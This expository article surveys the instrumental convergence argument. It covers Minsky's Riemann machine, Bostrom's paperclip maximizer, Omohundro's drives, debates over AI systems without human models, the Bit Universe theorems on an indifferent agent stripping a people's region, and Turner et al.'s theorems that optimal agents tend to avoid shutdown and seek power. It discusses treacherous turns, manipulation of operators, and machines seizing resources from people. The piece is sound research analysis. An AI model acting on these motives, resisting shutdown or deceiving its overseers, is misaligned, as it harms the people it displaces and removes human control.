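# Resource acquisition and environmental change by optimizers indifferent to people

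## The argument that an indifferent optimizer would use what people live on

A machine that pursues a goal may need matter, energy, land or computing power, which people need too. Writers on artificial intelligence have argued since at least the 1990s that a very capable machine could ruin or end people's lives without hostility, and perhaps without representing people at all. It would use the resources to achieve its goal, and the loss to people would not affect how well that goal was met. The argument is usually called *instrumental convergence*, the claim that very different final goals call for many of the same means.

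A program that plans routes for a parcel company is an example of an *optimizer*, a system that searches for the actions or designs that score best on some objective. The *objective* is the quantity the system tries to maximize, here the number of parcels delivered per hour; other writers call it a utility function or a reward function. To score a route before a van drives it, the program needs a *world model*, which is whatever a system uses to predict the results of its actions. Here, that is a road map, speed limits and a congestion forecast. The part of the forecast that predicts how commuters behave at five o'clock is a *human model*, because it represents people, their behaviour or their preferences. The *action space* is the set of all actions a system can take. This program can only print a list of turns, so it is an *output-only system*, one whose only actions are to return answers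 of a fixed kind.

Suppose the quickest route runs down a narrow street past a school. If the program maximizes only parcels per hour, it will send every van that way, and the noise and fumes won't affect its score. Its objective is *indifferent*, meaning that its value does not depend on what happens to people or the place they live in. The company could, for example, replace it with a *bounded objective*, which the program can fully meet or which covers only a limited time, place or quantity, such as "deliver these forty parcels by six". It could also add an *impact penalty*, a term that lowers the score in proportion to how much the system changes the world or its own abilities.

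### From Minsky's machine to the sentence about atoms

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, once suggested that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, might take over all the resources of the Earth to build more powerful computers. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig recorded the remark in the 2003 edition of their AI textbook, though *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a short reference entry on the Alignment Forum, says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky. The reasoning is that more computers make a proof more likely, more matter can be turned into more computers, and the objective gives the program no reason to leave any matter alone.

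In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a version of the example in which the machine makes paperclips instead of working on a proof. Its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then growing parts of the universe into paperclips or equipment for making them. Bostrom has said he does not expect this particular scenario to happen. He chose a silly goal to show that a machine can be dangerous even if its goal is not malicious.

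The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro turned the stories into a general claim in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm and their objectives from change, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives" and wrote that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for designers to counteract them. His follow-up, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), uses the example of a chess robot that needs computing power and money. It adds that systems would gain protection by copying themselves and spreading the copies out in space.

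Bostrom gave the idea its present name in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help achieve almost any final goal. These are called *convergent instrumental goals*, and the standard examples are acquiring energy and staying in operation. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. His example was filing a tax return, which is a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies even though nobody feels a drive to do it. In this literature, *power* means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

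Bostrom paired the thesis with another, the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. On this view, intelligence alone would not stop a machine capable of taking the planet apart from wanting to. He claimed only that such combinations are logically possible, which leaves open how likely engineers are to build one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the best-known version of the argument. He said that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." The sentence first appeared in print in his chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The draft on Yudkowsky's site (2008) carries a 2007 copyright,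 so the wording may be slightly older than the book. He later tied the sentence to the convergence thesis in a passage preserved in the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, arguing that a galaxy full of happy beings and paperclips both take matter and energy to make.

The idea is older than the sentence. On 27 March 1999, Bostrom (1999) replied to a mailing-list post headed "Yudkowsky's AI (again)", in which Billy Brown had doubted that a superintelligence would care about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom answered that if it would be better off with these atoms, "however slightly", everyone could be dead unless people had made sure that the machine was ethical. Much of the argument depends on the words "however slightly", because any gain is reason enough to take the atoms if the machine sees no reason against it.

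Brown (1999) replied two days later that the gain might be negative. A mind running 10^12 times faster than a human one would find moving bulk matter agonizingly slow. It would turn a few cubic metres into a computer and then leave for somewhere with more useful physics, perhaps the surface of a neutron star. Brown also expected such a mind to work out its own ethics, which he thought more likely to be correct than ours, and he named Yudkowsky as sharing that expectation. His speculation about neutron stars is no firmer than the scenario it answers, but he had found a real gap, because a system's ability to use something does not establish that using it is worth the time and effort.

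### Five conditions

Yudkowsky later broke the argument into premises and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which ones he denied. Caplan (2016) published the list with his answers. The first premise is orthogonality and the second is instrumental convergence. Under the second, Yudkowsky wrote that leaving people alive has an opportunity cost. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the first premise too full of jargon to judge.

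For testing the argument on actual systems a different division works better. An indifferent optimizer harms people through its use of resources when five things are true of it together:

1. More resources serve the objective.
2. The system's actions can reach those resources, directly or through a chain of steps.
3. The system knows enough to get them, or can learn enough.
4. Taking them harms people, because people need the same things or because the use spoils the place they live in.
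5. Nothing in the objective or the design makes the system stop.

Omohundro and Bostrom argued mainly that resources help a system achieve its goals. They largely assumed that the system has reach and knowledge, since they were writing about very advanced systems. The sentence about atoms asserts the harm. Any of these conditions can fail for a given machine. The routing program would deliver more parcels if it had more vans, but it can only print directions, so it will never acquire one.

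Bostrom listed some exceptions even to the claim about resources. A means can stop being useful. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its brain. An all-powerful agent might likewise skip a technology it foresees no use for, or one that would take too many resources to develop.

Bostrom gave a reason to doubt that a modest goal would make the system stop acquiring resources. Suppose an agent must make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still raise the probability that it succeeded by counting them again, testing them against the specification, and then checking the tests. Each check raises the probability less than the last, but if checking has no downside for the agent and no other action scores higher, it will keep checking and keep acquiring resources to check with.

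Bostrom's argument depends mostly on the proviso that using resources does not lower the agent's score. Suppose the chance of a mistake starts at one in a hundred and every check halves it. The first check then raises the expected score by 0.005 of the full score, the second by 0.0025, and the fourteenth by less than a millionth. If each check also subtracts a millionth of the full score, the agent stops after thirteen. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written on AI safety, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that well-bounded final goals do not in general produce unbounded instrumental ones. His position is closer to Bostrom's than it sounds, because Bostrom described what a bounded goal permits when resource use carries no penalty, and a designer can add one.

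Impatience is a weaker limit on resource acquisition because, as Bostrom observed, an agent that discounts distant gains also discounts what it will spend to get them. Suppose the agent discounts the future exponentially, so that a gain at time *t* counts for only e^(−*rt*) of its face value. Because nothing travels faster than light, its stock of matter can grow only as a power of *t*, and the present value of distant acquisitions shrinks toward zero. But when the agent decides whether to send one more probe, which would use resources *C* and bring in *R*, it compares e^(−*rt*)*R* with e^(−*rt*)*C*. The discount factor cancels, apart from a constant for the delay between spending and collecting, so the agent keeps sending probes as long as the return, adjusted for that delay, exceeds the resources used.

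### Placing no value on people, and having no model of them

A system can place no value on people or have no model of them, and either can occur without the other, though the two tend to blur together in these stories.

A poker program may have a detailed model of its opponents, including how often each one bluffs on the last card, but it is indifferent to them because its objective counts only chips. The controller that keeps a submarine's air breathable is the opposite case. Its objective is to hold oxygen and carbon dioxide within certain limits, so its score depends on the state of a place where people live, but its world model represents gas concentrations and fan speeds, not the sailors.

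In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom remarked that human beings might be potential threats to a superintelligence and that "they certainly constitute physical resources". A system could harm people for either reason, but treating them as a threat requires a model of human behavior, because the system has to predict that they will switch it off or compete with it. A system without such a model could still dig up the ore under a town, which takes only machinery and knowledge of geology. But many valuable things, such as money, permits and other people's computers, are hard to get without some understanding of how people behave.

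### The case for capable systems without human models

Some researchers have proposed deliberately keeping AI systems ignorant of people. Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI argued for this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They were chiefly concerned with models of what people approve of, which researchers train on stated preferences, observed behaviour or ratings. They called for more work on safe designs that use no human models.

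Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument concerns *independent audits*. Imagine a system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Engineers test it on invented city data, and the plans look good. This is decent evidence that the plans are good if the system has no model of the people judging them. With such a model, the search may have found plans that suit the judges, and bad plans that look good may be easier to find than good ones. Kumar and Garrabrant compared this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, so that the score becomes a worse measure of the student's knowledge as it rises. They admitted that some of the problem remains without human models, because engineers who reject odd plans and debug the system are themselves selecting for plans that get past them, but they considered that pressure weaker.

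They also worried about manipulation, because a system with a good psychological model of its operators can much more easily hide its activity from them or persuade them. They wrote that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". They also expected bugs to be milder in systems that don't model people. If a programmer flips a plus to a minus in an objective built on human preferences, the system pursues what people most want to avoid. The same mistake in a puzzle-solver doesn't have this effect because its objective contains no human preferences to invert.

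They acknowledged several difficulties. It is unclear how to direct a system toward useful work without using information about what people want, and explicit specifications usually leave out something people care about. Tasks also contain information about people, since a transit network is for passengers and even abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever set them. Modelling humans may also be the best way to perform well. A system that learns from human text and video is much more likely to form human models than one that learns in a computer-generated world, which is a serious obstacle for anyone who starts from today's language models.

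Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, argued the opposing view in a recorded conversation with Garrabrant in February 2021. Garrabrant's main reason had changed by then. He thought that overseers might one day learn to tell a system thinking about physics from one thinking about humans, but had little hope that they could tell benign thinking about humans from manipulative thinking. Shah answered that the task mostly determines how much a system models people, whatever the source of its training feedback, and that human trainers can produce a physics system that knows little about humans. He conceded during the conversation that a system receives more information about people when people judge its reasoning as well as its results. He put the increase at tenfold for physics, a number he said he had made up, and at about one percent for sales or marketing, because those tasks already involve a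 lot of information about people.

Shah's larger objection was that general scientific reasoning would be hard to develop without human models. He cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, as a narrow scientific system built without them. For general reasoning, developers without human examples would probably need something like an evolutionary search, which is harder to run and, as Garrabrant granted, yields reasoning that is harder to understand. Shah rated the approach with human feedback as more than 100 times as likely to work. Garrabrant held that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk and that researchers should study both, though he did not claim to have a plan that would work.

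Shah also thought that a science-only system would become less safe as it grew more capable. A system somewhat smarter than people that knew nothing about them would be unlikely to manage a *treacherous turn*, in which a machine behaves well until it can get away with behaving badly. A far more capable system with its own goals might seek more resources. It would then have a reason to learn about the outside world, including people, and it could learn quickly.

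Nearly all of this concerns manipulation and deception, which leaves open the risk of harm from resource use. A system that never learns that people exist cannot lie to them, but it can still build on their farmland. In discussing bugs, Kumar and Garrabrant wrote that if engineers intend a bounded task but mistakenly build an unbounded optimizer, it is better for its objective to be something abstract, like solving puzzles. It probably is better, if the alternative is a machine that pursues the reverse of human wishes. But an unbounded puzzle-solver with a wide enough action space is Minsky's machine. They also wanted research on ways to measure side effects and to contain systems that make no reference to people, and neither would be needed if knowing nothing of people were enough to make a system safe.

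## A toy universe with one region the agent does not care about

Omohundro and Bostrom made their case in words, so it is hard to tell what has to be true before an indifferent machine would strip a place where people live for resources. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, rewrote the argument as a small mathematical model. Some authors date the work to 2015 because MIRI announced it that November in *New paper* (2015).

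They were answering, among others, people who expected a powerful machine with no interest in humans to leave them alone and pursue its goals elsewhere. To test that, they needed a toy universe with regions away from humans where the machine could do so.

### Regions, resources and lunches

The model universe consists of *n* separate regions. At each time step, region *i* is in some state *s*ᵢ, and the agent picks an action for every region. A fixed rule for each region determines its next state from its current state and the agent's action there. The agent also divides a stock of resources among the regions. The resources it allocates to a region determine what it can do there, and an action may use up, return or produce resources. Resources include technology as well as matter and energy. The model can represent space travel by giving the agent only useless actions in a distant region until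 it has spent the resources needed to get there.

The agent's utility is a sum over the regions, *U*(*s*) = *U*₁(*s*₁) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ), and the agent always follows a plan that maximizes the utility of the final state. It is indifferent to region *i* if *U*ᵢ is constant, so that the region adds the same number to the total whatever happens there.

A *null action* is one that produces no new resources, though it can change a region completely. Paving a meadow is a null action if it yields nothing the agent can use. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for a single region that may borrow resources, returns them at every step, and at some point yields something extra. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that borrows nothing. Using a shovel to dig up coal is a cheap lunch, because the agent ends up with the coal and still has the shovel.

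Benson-Tilsen and Soares gave a different example, solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make and return it later. The panels don't strictly fit their definition, which requires the agent to get its resources back at every step. The theorems therefore cover fewer cases than the surrounding discussion suggests, although the reasoning extends easily to investments that eventually return the resources put into them.

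### Three theorems

Theorem 1 applies when an agent has an optimal strategy and region *i*, to which it is indifferent, offers a cheap lunch using only resources the strategy leaves idle. In that case, some optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*. The proof adds the lunch to the original strategy. The lunch returns the resources it uses, so the agent can still do everything it had planned elsewhere, and the change in region *i* doesn't affect the score. The new strategy is therefore also optimal. A free lunch requires no resources, so it can be added to any strategy in the same way.

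Theorem 2 gives conditions under which every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*. Let *u* be the best score the agent can reach in the other regions without resources from region *i*. The conditions are that some plan *b* for those other regions scores more, *U*(*b*) > *u*, and that a compatible cheap lunch in region *i* supplies the resources *b* requires. The combined plan then scores *U*(*b*) + *u*ᵢ, where *u*ᵢ is the constant score the agent gets from region *i* whatever happens there. A strategy with only null actions in region *i* scores at most *u* + *u*ᵢ, which is less.

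Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about the region, but not very much. Let Δ*u*ᵢ be the difference between the highest and lowest values that *U*ᵢ can take. If *U*(*b*) > *u* + Δ*u*ᵢ, the conclusion of Theorem 2 still holds. The proof considers the worst case, in which the combined plan leaves region *i* in the state the agent likes least and the rival plan leaves it in the state the agent likes most. The agent still prefers the combined plan, because that plan's advantage elsewhere is larger than Δ*u*ᵢ.

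The authors admitted that the mathematics is not difficult and that it will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The exercise is useful because it makes the assumptions explicit. The theorems assume four of the five conditions listed earlier: the resources help, the agent can reach them, it knows how to get them, and it doesn't care enough about the region to stop. They don't establish the remaining condition, harm to people. Any action that brings in new resources is non-null, so buying timber from the inhabitants would satisfy the conclusion of Theorem 2 as well as burning down their forest would.

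The theorems don't use a model of the inhabitants, either, and their proofs hold unchanged for an empty region. People would be part of the state *s*ᵢ, along with the rocks and the rivers, and the agent needs only the rule for how the region responds to each action. If people there react to what the agent does, the rule has to include their reactions, so an agent that knows the rule can predict them without having a concept of a person.

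### Eight bits

The paper includes a toy example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of *m* bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. In each region, the agent can burn one bit per step, which permanently turns a 0 or 1 into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or vice versa. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, with each 1 multiplied by its region's weight.

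The toy universe has two regions of four bits each. The outer region starts as 0000 and has weight 1. The people's region starts as 1010 and has weight 0, so the agent is indifferent to it.

If the agent leaves the people's region alone, it must burn one outer bit to get the energy to flip another. Its best strategy is then to burn two outer bits and flip the other two, which scores 2. If it burns the people's four bits instead, it gets four units of energy, flips all four outer bits and scores 4. Burning is a free lunch here, *u* is 2 and *U*(*b*) is 4, so Theorem 2 applies and every optimal strategy takes energy from the people's region.

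If the people's region instead has a weight of 0.3, its four bits can be worth from 0 to 1.2 in total, so Δ*u* is 1.2. Since 4 is more than 2 + 1.2, Theorem 3 applies and the agent still raids the region. At a weight of 0.5, Δ*u* is 2, and 4 is not more than 2 + 2, so we can no longer use Theorem 3 to determine whether the agent raids the region.

The region is still not safe at that weight. The theorem gives a cautious sufficient condition for raiding, because it assumes the rival plan gets a perfect 1111 in the people's region without spending energy. The agent would actually have to spend two units of energy to turn 1010 into 1111. It can reach only 3 without burning anything in the people's region, while strategies that burn some or all of the people's bits reach 4. The table gives the best outcomes for several weights.

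| Weight of people's region | Outer region at the end | People's region at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1111 | XXXX | 4 |
| 0.3 | 1111 | XXXX | 4 |
| 0.5 (a tie) | 1111 or 111X | XXXX or 1X1X | 4 |
| 0.8 | 111X | 1X1X | 4.6 |
| 2 | 1XXX | 1111 | 9 |

The original 1010 doesn't survive at any of these weights. At a weight of 2, the agent burns three outer bits and uses the energy to flip one outer bit and the people's two 0s. All its actions in their region are null, because flipping a bit yields no resources, but they still change half of the region. That is fine if the people like 1s as much as the agent does, but if 1010 was their town and the 0s were its streets, they have lost the streets.

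Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that if the people's region has any positive weight, at most one 0 remains there at the end. They concluded that the agent never leaves the region alone, and that people probably won't like the result because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's.

The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objected that this last step goes well beyond the mathematics. He also pointed out that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from human designers, who could simply give the people's region a large one. Resources would then flow into it. (His summary of the Bit Universe lets the agent burn only 1s and adds up utility over every time step, neither of which is in the original, but the objection doesn't depend on either.)

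Thorstad is right that nothing in the paper makes a low weight likely. But the last row of the table shows that a large weight isn't enough, because the agent then puts more effort into giving people something they may not want. The general model allows a utility function that protects them. Suppose the agent gets 3 points if the people's region ends as exactly 1010 and nothing for any other state. Leaving it alone then scores 2 + 3 = 5, which beats the 4 from burning it. So the designers have to know which state is worth protecting and write it into the objective correctly. That is easy for four bits, but the theorems don't show how hard it would be for a planet. Benson-Tilsen and Soares saw two ways to avoid the problem, choosing a better objective or not building maximizers at all.

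### What the model assumes

The model assumes that the agent always finds the best plan, which, as the authors acknowledged, is close to assuming that it knows everything. They argued that if a perfect maximizer would strip a region, a powerful system that only approximates one would probably strip it too if it could figure out how. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this dependence on knowledge explicit by defining an instrumental incentive relative to a particular model *M* of the environment. Action *a* is favoured over *b* when the expected value *V*ₘ(*a*) exceeds *V*ₘ(*b*), with the drawbacks of both included. If *M* is wrong, the favoured action may fail or make things worse. An agent in the Bit Universe that didn't know the people's bits could burn would leave them alone. An agent that expected two units of energy from each bit might irreversibly burn all of them at a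 weight where it should have kept the 1s.

Perfect knowledge also removes one motive in the original stories. Minsky's machine would use the Earth's matter for computers because it hasn't found the proof yet. An agent that already knows the best plan has no need to think harder, so the machine fits the model awkwardly. The authors suspected that a version with limited agents would reveal further instrumental goals, including acquiring computing power and information about logical truths that are hard to compute.

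The regions are independent of each other except through the agent's stock of resources, so smoke from a factory in one region can't drift into the next. The model therefore leaves out pollution and every other harm that spills over from work done elsewhere, and in that respect it makes indifference look safer than it is. It also leaves out opposition, which makes indifference look more dangerous than it is. The agent stands outside the universe, and nobody in any region can switch it off. Benson-Tilsen and Soares noted that one could add states in which the agent loses all its effective actions, but they considered this fix somewhat ad hoc.

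The argument also assumes that the region yields a net gain. Suppose the agent must use some energy before it can burn anything in the people's region, which again has weight 0. If entry takes one unit, the agent burns one outer bit to enter, burns the people's four bits, and flips the three remaining outer bits, for a score of 3. That beats the 2 it scores by staying out, even though Theorem 2 no longer applies because the agent never recovers the energy used to enter. If entry takes two units, it scores 2 either way. If entry takes three, the agent stays out despite its indifference, because entering would lower its score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought the Earth's surface so rich in energy that an agent would gain more from stripping it than it used up, but that is a claim about the Earth that no theorem supports.

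Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objected that the environment is too specific. The model has discrete regions, choices about how to divide resources among them, and particular rules for how each region changes and produces new resources. Bostrom's thesis was supposed to hold across a wide range of situations, so a result about one kind of universe gives it only limited support. The objection is fair, but the proof of Theorem 2 uses little of this structure. It relies mainly on the fact that a maximizer will not choose a worse plan when a better one is available. The hard part is determining whether a better plan exists, and the answer could differ in another environment. Most later theorems start from a different model, developed by Alexander Turner and colleagues.

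A more basic worry is that an agent may not pursue what would help it reach its goals, a distinction Thorstad (2026) draws in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects to scenarios that assume a single optimizer with one overriding goal. It argues that evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function and make do with compromises and sometimes random choices.

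The regional model cannot represent this gap, since its agent does whatever scores highest. One could put Thorstad's scruples into the utility function, but then the agent would no longer be indifferent. So the theorems apply to systems that maximize and are indifferent, or nearly so. Thorstad remarked in 2024 that it is no great discovery that such an agent would treat people badly, and compared its indifference to his own toward the coffee beans he grinds every morning.

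### Why trade might protect people, and when it would stop

One reply to the model is that people are worth more alive, even to an indifferent machine. Mark Waser, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that cooperation is itself a convergent instrumental goal. He restated the argument in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* (2014), writing that any intelligence with enough foresight will see that ignoring other people's interests works only until "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches." J. Storrs Hall, who wrote *Beyond AI*, made a more economic argument, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares summarized as the claim that powerful AI systems would behave ethically to gain from trade and comparative advantage.

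Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a machine can make ten circuit boards or five tonnes of grain in an hour, while a village can make one board or two tonnes. In the time it takes to produce a tonne of grain, the machine could make two boards and the village could make half a board. Both therefore gain if the village trades its grain for the machine's boards at one board per tonne.

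Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied that their agent will trade, but only as long as trading brings in more than taking the resources by force or other means. They thought Waser's assumption was reasonable for a machine that isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. A machine with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage might be able to rearrange the region without people being able to stop it, and it would do so if that yielded more than trade.

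As the reply shows, the argument from comparative advantage compares trading only with not trading, and leaves out what the machine could gain by using the village's land itself. Suppose trade with the village yields 10 units a year, the machine's own equipment on the same land would yield 12, and taking the land uses up 100 units once, counting resistance and damage. After *T* years, trade has yielded 10*T* and conquest 12*T* − 100. Conquest has yielded more after 50 years, or after 10 if the machine becomes strong enough to take the land using only 20 units. If trade instead yields 12 a year and the machine's own use of the land yields 10, trade always yields more, even if taking the land uses up nothing.

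Waser's villagers make taking harder, but this protects people only while they can hurt the machine. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel identified this weakness in *Ethics as an Attractor* (2008). He thought ethical behaviour might well emerge among agents of roughly equal ability. If two groups differed greatly in ability, he expected each to be ethical within itself and the stronger to exploit the weaker. Waser replied in the comments that slavery had ended without needing a revolt, because it was economically less viable than cooperation. This is the right kind of answer because it concerns the yearly income, not the difficulty of conquest. But Goertzel pointed out that enslaved people had never been much less capable than their enslavers, so the history of slavery can't settle what happens when one side is far more capable.

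By 2014 Waser's argument relied on the value of what people contribute. Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman had asked what would happen if an AI were too powerful for people to threaten, and he replied that many diverse minds outperform a single immense one, so sociability would eventually win even then. If he is right, people's contributions stay valuable indefinitely, which would give a machine a reason to keep some diverse minds around, although it could perhaps build those itself. He also conceded that a badly designed intelligence could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem.

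*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson 2025) gives a further, economic argument for restraint. In its simple model, an acquisitive superintelligence refrains from "full predation" under what Thompson calls surprisingly weak conditions. He draws partly on the idea of encompassing interest, which is that a ruler who takes a share of everything his subjects produce loses income by ruining them. The argument is sound but limited, because a ruler can stop well short of full predation and still leave people very poor. It also requires people to keep producing more than the ruler could get by replacing them, which is again the comparison between 10 and 12.

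In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of *Beyond AI*, Hall argues that people have become morally better as they became smarter and that machines will go further. Such a machine would not be indifferent to people, so the theorems would give no reason to expect it to strip the region. Hall's argument conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that greater intelligence need not bring better values.

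Trade also requires knowledge that taking does not. The agent in the toy universe knows how every region responds to every action, so it will find a bargain with the inhabitants if one beats the alternatives. A real system without a model of humans may never learn that anything in the region can make an offer or keep a promise, so it could strip the region even when trading would have served its objective better.

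## Pac-Man without a score: theorems on power-seeking

The agent in the Bit Universe had a known objective, and the theorems described what a maximizer of that objective would do. Nobody knows what objectives future systems will have. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues therefore kept the environment fixed, varied the objective, and asked for what share of possible objectives a given action would be best. Alexander Turner was a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and his co-author Rohin Shah also debated human models with Garrabrant.

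### A game with no score

Turner and colleagues worked with *Markov decision processes*, which describe an agent acting one step at a time. Each has finite sets of states and actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. Usually it also has a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. They removed the reward function. Pac-Man without its score still has a maze, a player and ghosts that kill the player, but no outcome counts as better than any other.

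Suppose an agent is playing Pac-Man and a ghost is just to its left. Going left ends the game and leaves the agent forever in a single state, the game-over screen with every piece where it stood. Going right keeps thousands of other endings possible. Whatever the rewards are, a patient agent should go left only if that one screen has a higher reward than anything it could settle into by staying alive. Few ways of assigning rewards meet that condition.

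Most of these reward functions are nothing like Pac-Man's real score. Some give more reward for a different game-over screen, with the player dead in another corner, so an agent maximizing one of them also has to stay alive until it reaches that corner.

### POWER in a small world

In a smaller world, we can calculate how often shutdown is the best choice. The agent starts in a hall with two exits. One leads to shutdown, which it can never leave. The other leads to a corridor with two rooms, A and B, and the agent can stay forever in whichever room it enters. The reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The agent maximizes its average reward over a very long run, so rewards along the way don't matter. It should shut down only if shutdown has the highest reward of the three states where it can stay forever. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so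 shutdown is best one time in three.

Turner and colleagues also wanted to measure how well placed an agent is before anyone knows its objective. Their measure is POWER, the average value that the agent could attain from a state:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the state, *R* is a reward function drawn at random from some distribution, and E is the average over those draws. *V*\* is the total discounted reward an agent collects from *s* onward if it acts optimally for *R*. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*, so an agent with γ near 1 is patient. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over its current state. The factor (1 − γ)/γ rescales the total, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

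In the shutdown state with reward *r*, the total is *r* + γ*r* + γ²*r* + …, which equals *r*/(1 − γ). Subtracting *r* leaves γ*r*/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives *r*. A random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/2, so the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2. From the corridor, the agent goes to the better room and stays there, so POWER is the average of the larger of two random numbers. The larger one is below *x* with probability *x*², so its average is the integral of *x* · 2*x* from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. With *n* rooms, the corridor's POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1). With a thousand rooms, it would be 1000/1001, and shutdown would be best only once in 1,001 draws.

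The step that leads to more POWER isn't always the best one. Turner and colleagues constructed an environment in which one step leads to a position with a POWER of 3/4, because the agent can still reach three lasting states from it. Another step leads to a position with a POWER of 2/3, from which the agent can reach only two. The step toward less POWER is best for two thirds of the reward functions drawn, because the other step is a detour for most of them.

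POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best plan. Some choice of ticket would win you the lottery, but the authors thought it wrong to say that you therefore have the power to win it. They illustrated this with an environment that has a left and a right side and more actions than anyone could ever try. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, almost every action leads to the same final state, and two more final states are each hidden behind a single action. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that knows the two hidden actions has a POWER of 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that doesn't know them can expect an average reward of only 1/2 on the right, so it does better on the left. Which side gives an agent more power therefore depends on what it knows, which was the third of the five conditions.

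### A vote among reward functions

These numbers depend on giving every state an independent reward from the same range. If only shutdown can carry a reward, it has the most POWER. To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues took an arbitrary reward function and considered all its permutations, which assign the same numbers to the states in a different order. They call this set the function's *orbit*.

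In the small world, suppose the rewards are 3 for shutdown, 2 for room A and 1 for room B. There are six ways to assign these numbers to the three lasting states. A room gets the 3 in four of them, which makes staying on the better choice, and shutdown gets it in the other two. If the hall and the corridor also have rewards and all five numbers differ, there are 120 permutations, and staying on is better in 80 of them.

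Here, one option beats another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many permutations favour the first as favour the second. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" because a tie is enough, although the paper also gives conditions under which at least one orbit must have a strict majority for the first option.

The proof considers two states where the options at one contain a copy of the options at the other, so that swapping some labels turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. The same swap turns any reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. It never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so at least as many reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

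Few environments contain such exact copies, and the paper acknowledges that this limits its results for arbitrary discount rates. The Pac-Man result applies to agents that maximize average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. Only the states and cycles where such an agent can end up matter to it, so the result covers many more environments. The results about POWER also hold for discount rates close enough to 1, but the paper leaves it to future work to prove the same for its results about which action is best.

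### Keeping options open and taking resources

Turner and colleagues proved theorems about keeping options open. They also conjectured, without proof, that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources, "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment." They wrote that they did not yet understand formally if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. As in the Bit Universe, no person appears in the theorems, and an operator who might switch the agent off is treated only as another way for it to end up in the shutdown state.

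A tendency to keep options open doesn't clearly imply a tendency to acquire resources, because using a resource also closes off options. In the paper's example, a robot moves through a room with a vase. Breaking the vase rules out every future in which it is whole, so optimal policies tend to avoid breaking it right away. By the same reasoning, an agent that might still have a use for a standing forest would have a reason not to fell it yet. That reason disappears once the agent's best plan needs the timber. In the Bit Universe, burning the people's bits closed off every other future for their region but opened up better ones elsewhere. We can't determine from a theorem about options which effect is larger on a real planet.

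### From optimal policies to trained systems

Real systems are rarely optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker requirement, retargetability. A decision procedure is *retargetable* if changing one of its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it toward different outcomes. They proved that retargetability is enough to produce a tendency to seek power, even when the agent sees only part of its environment.

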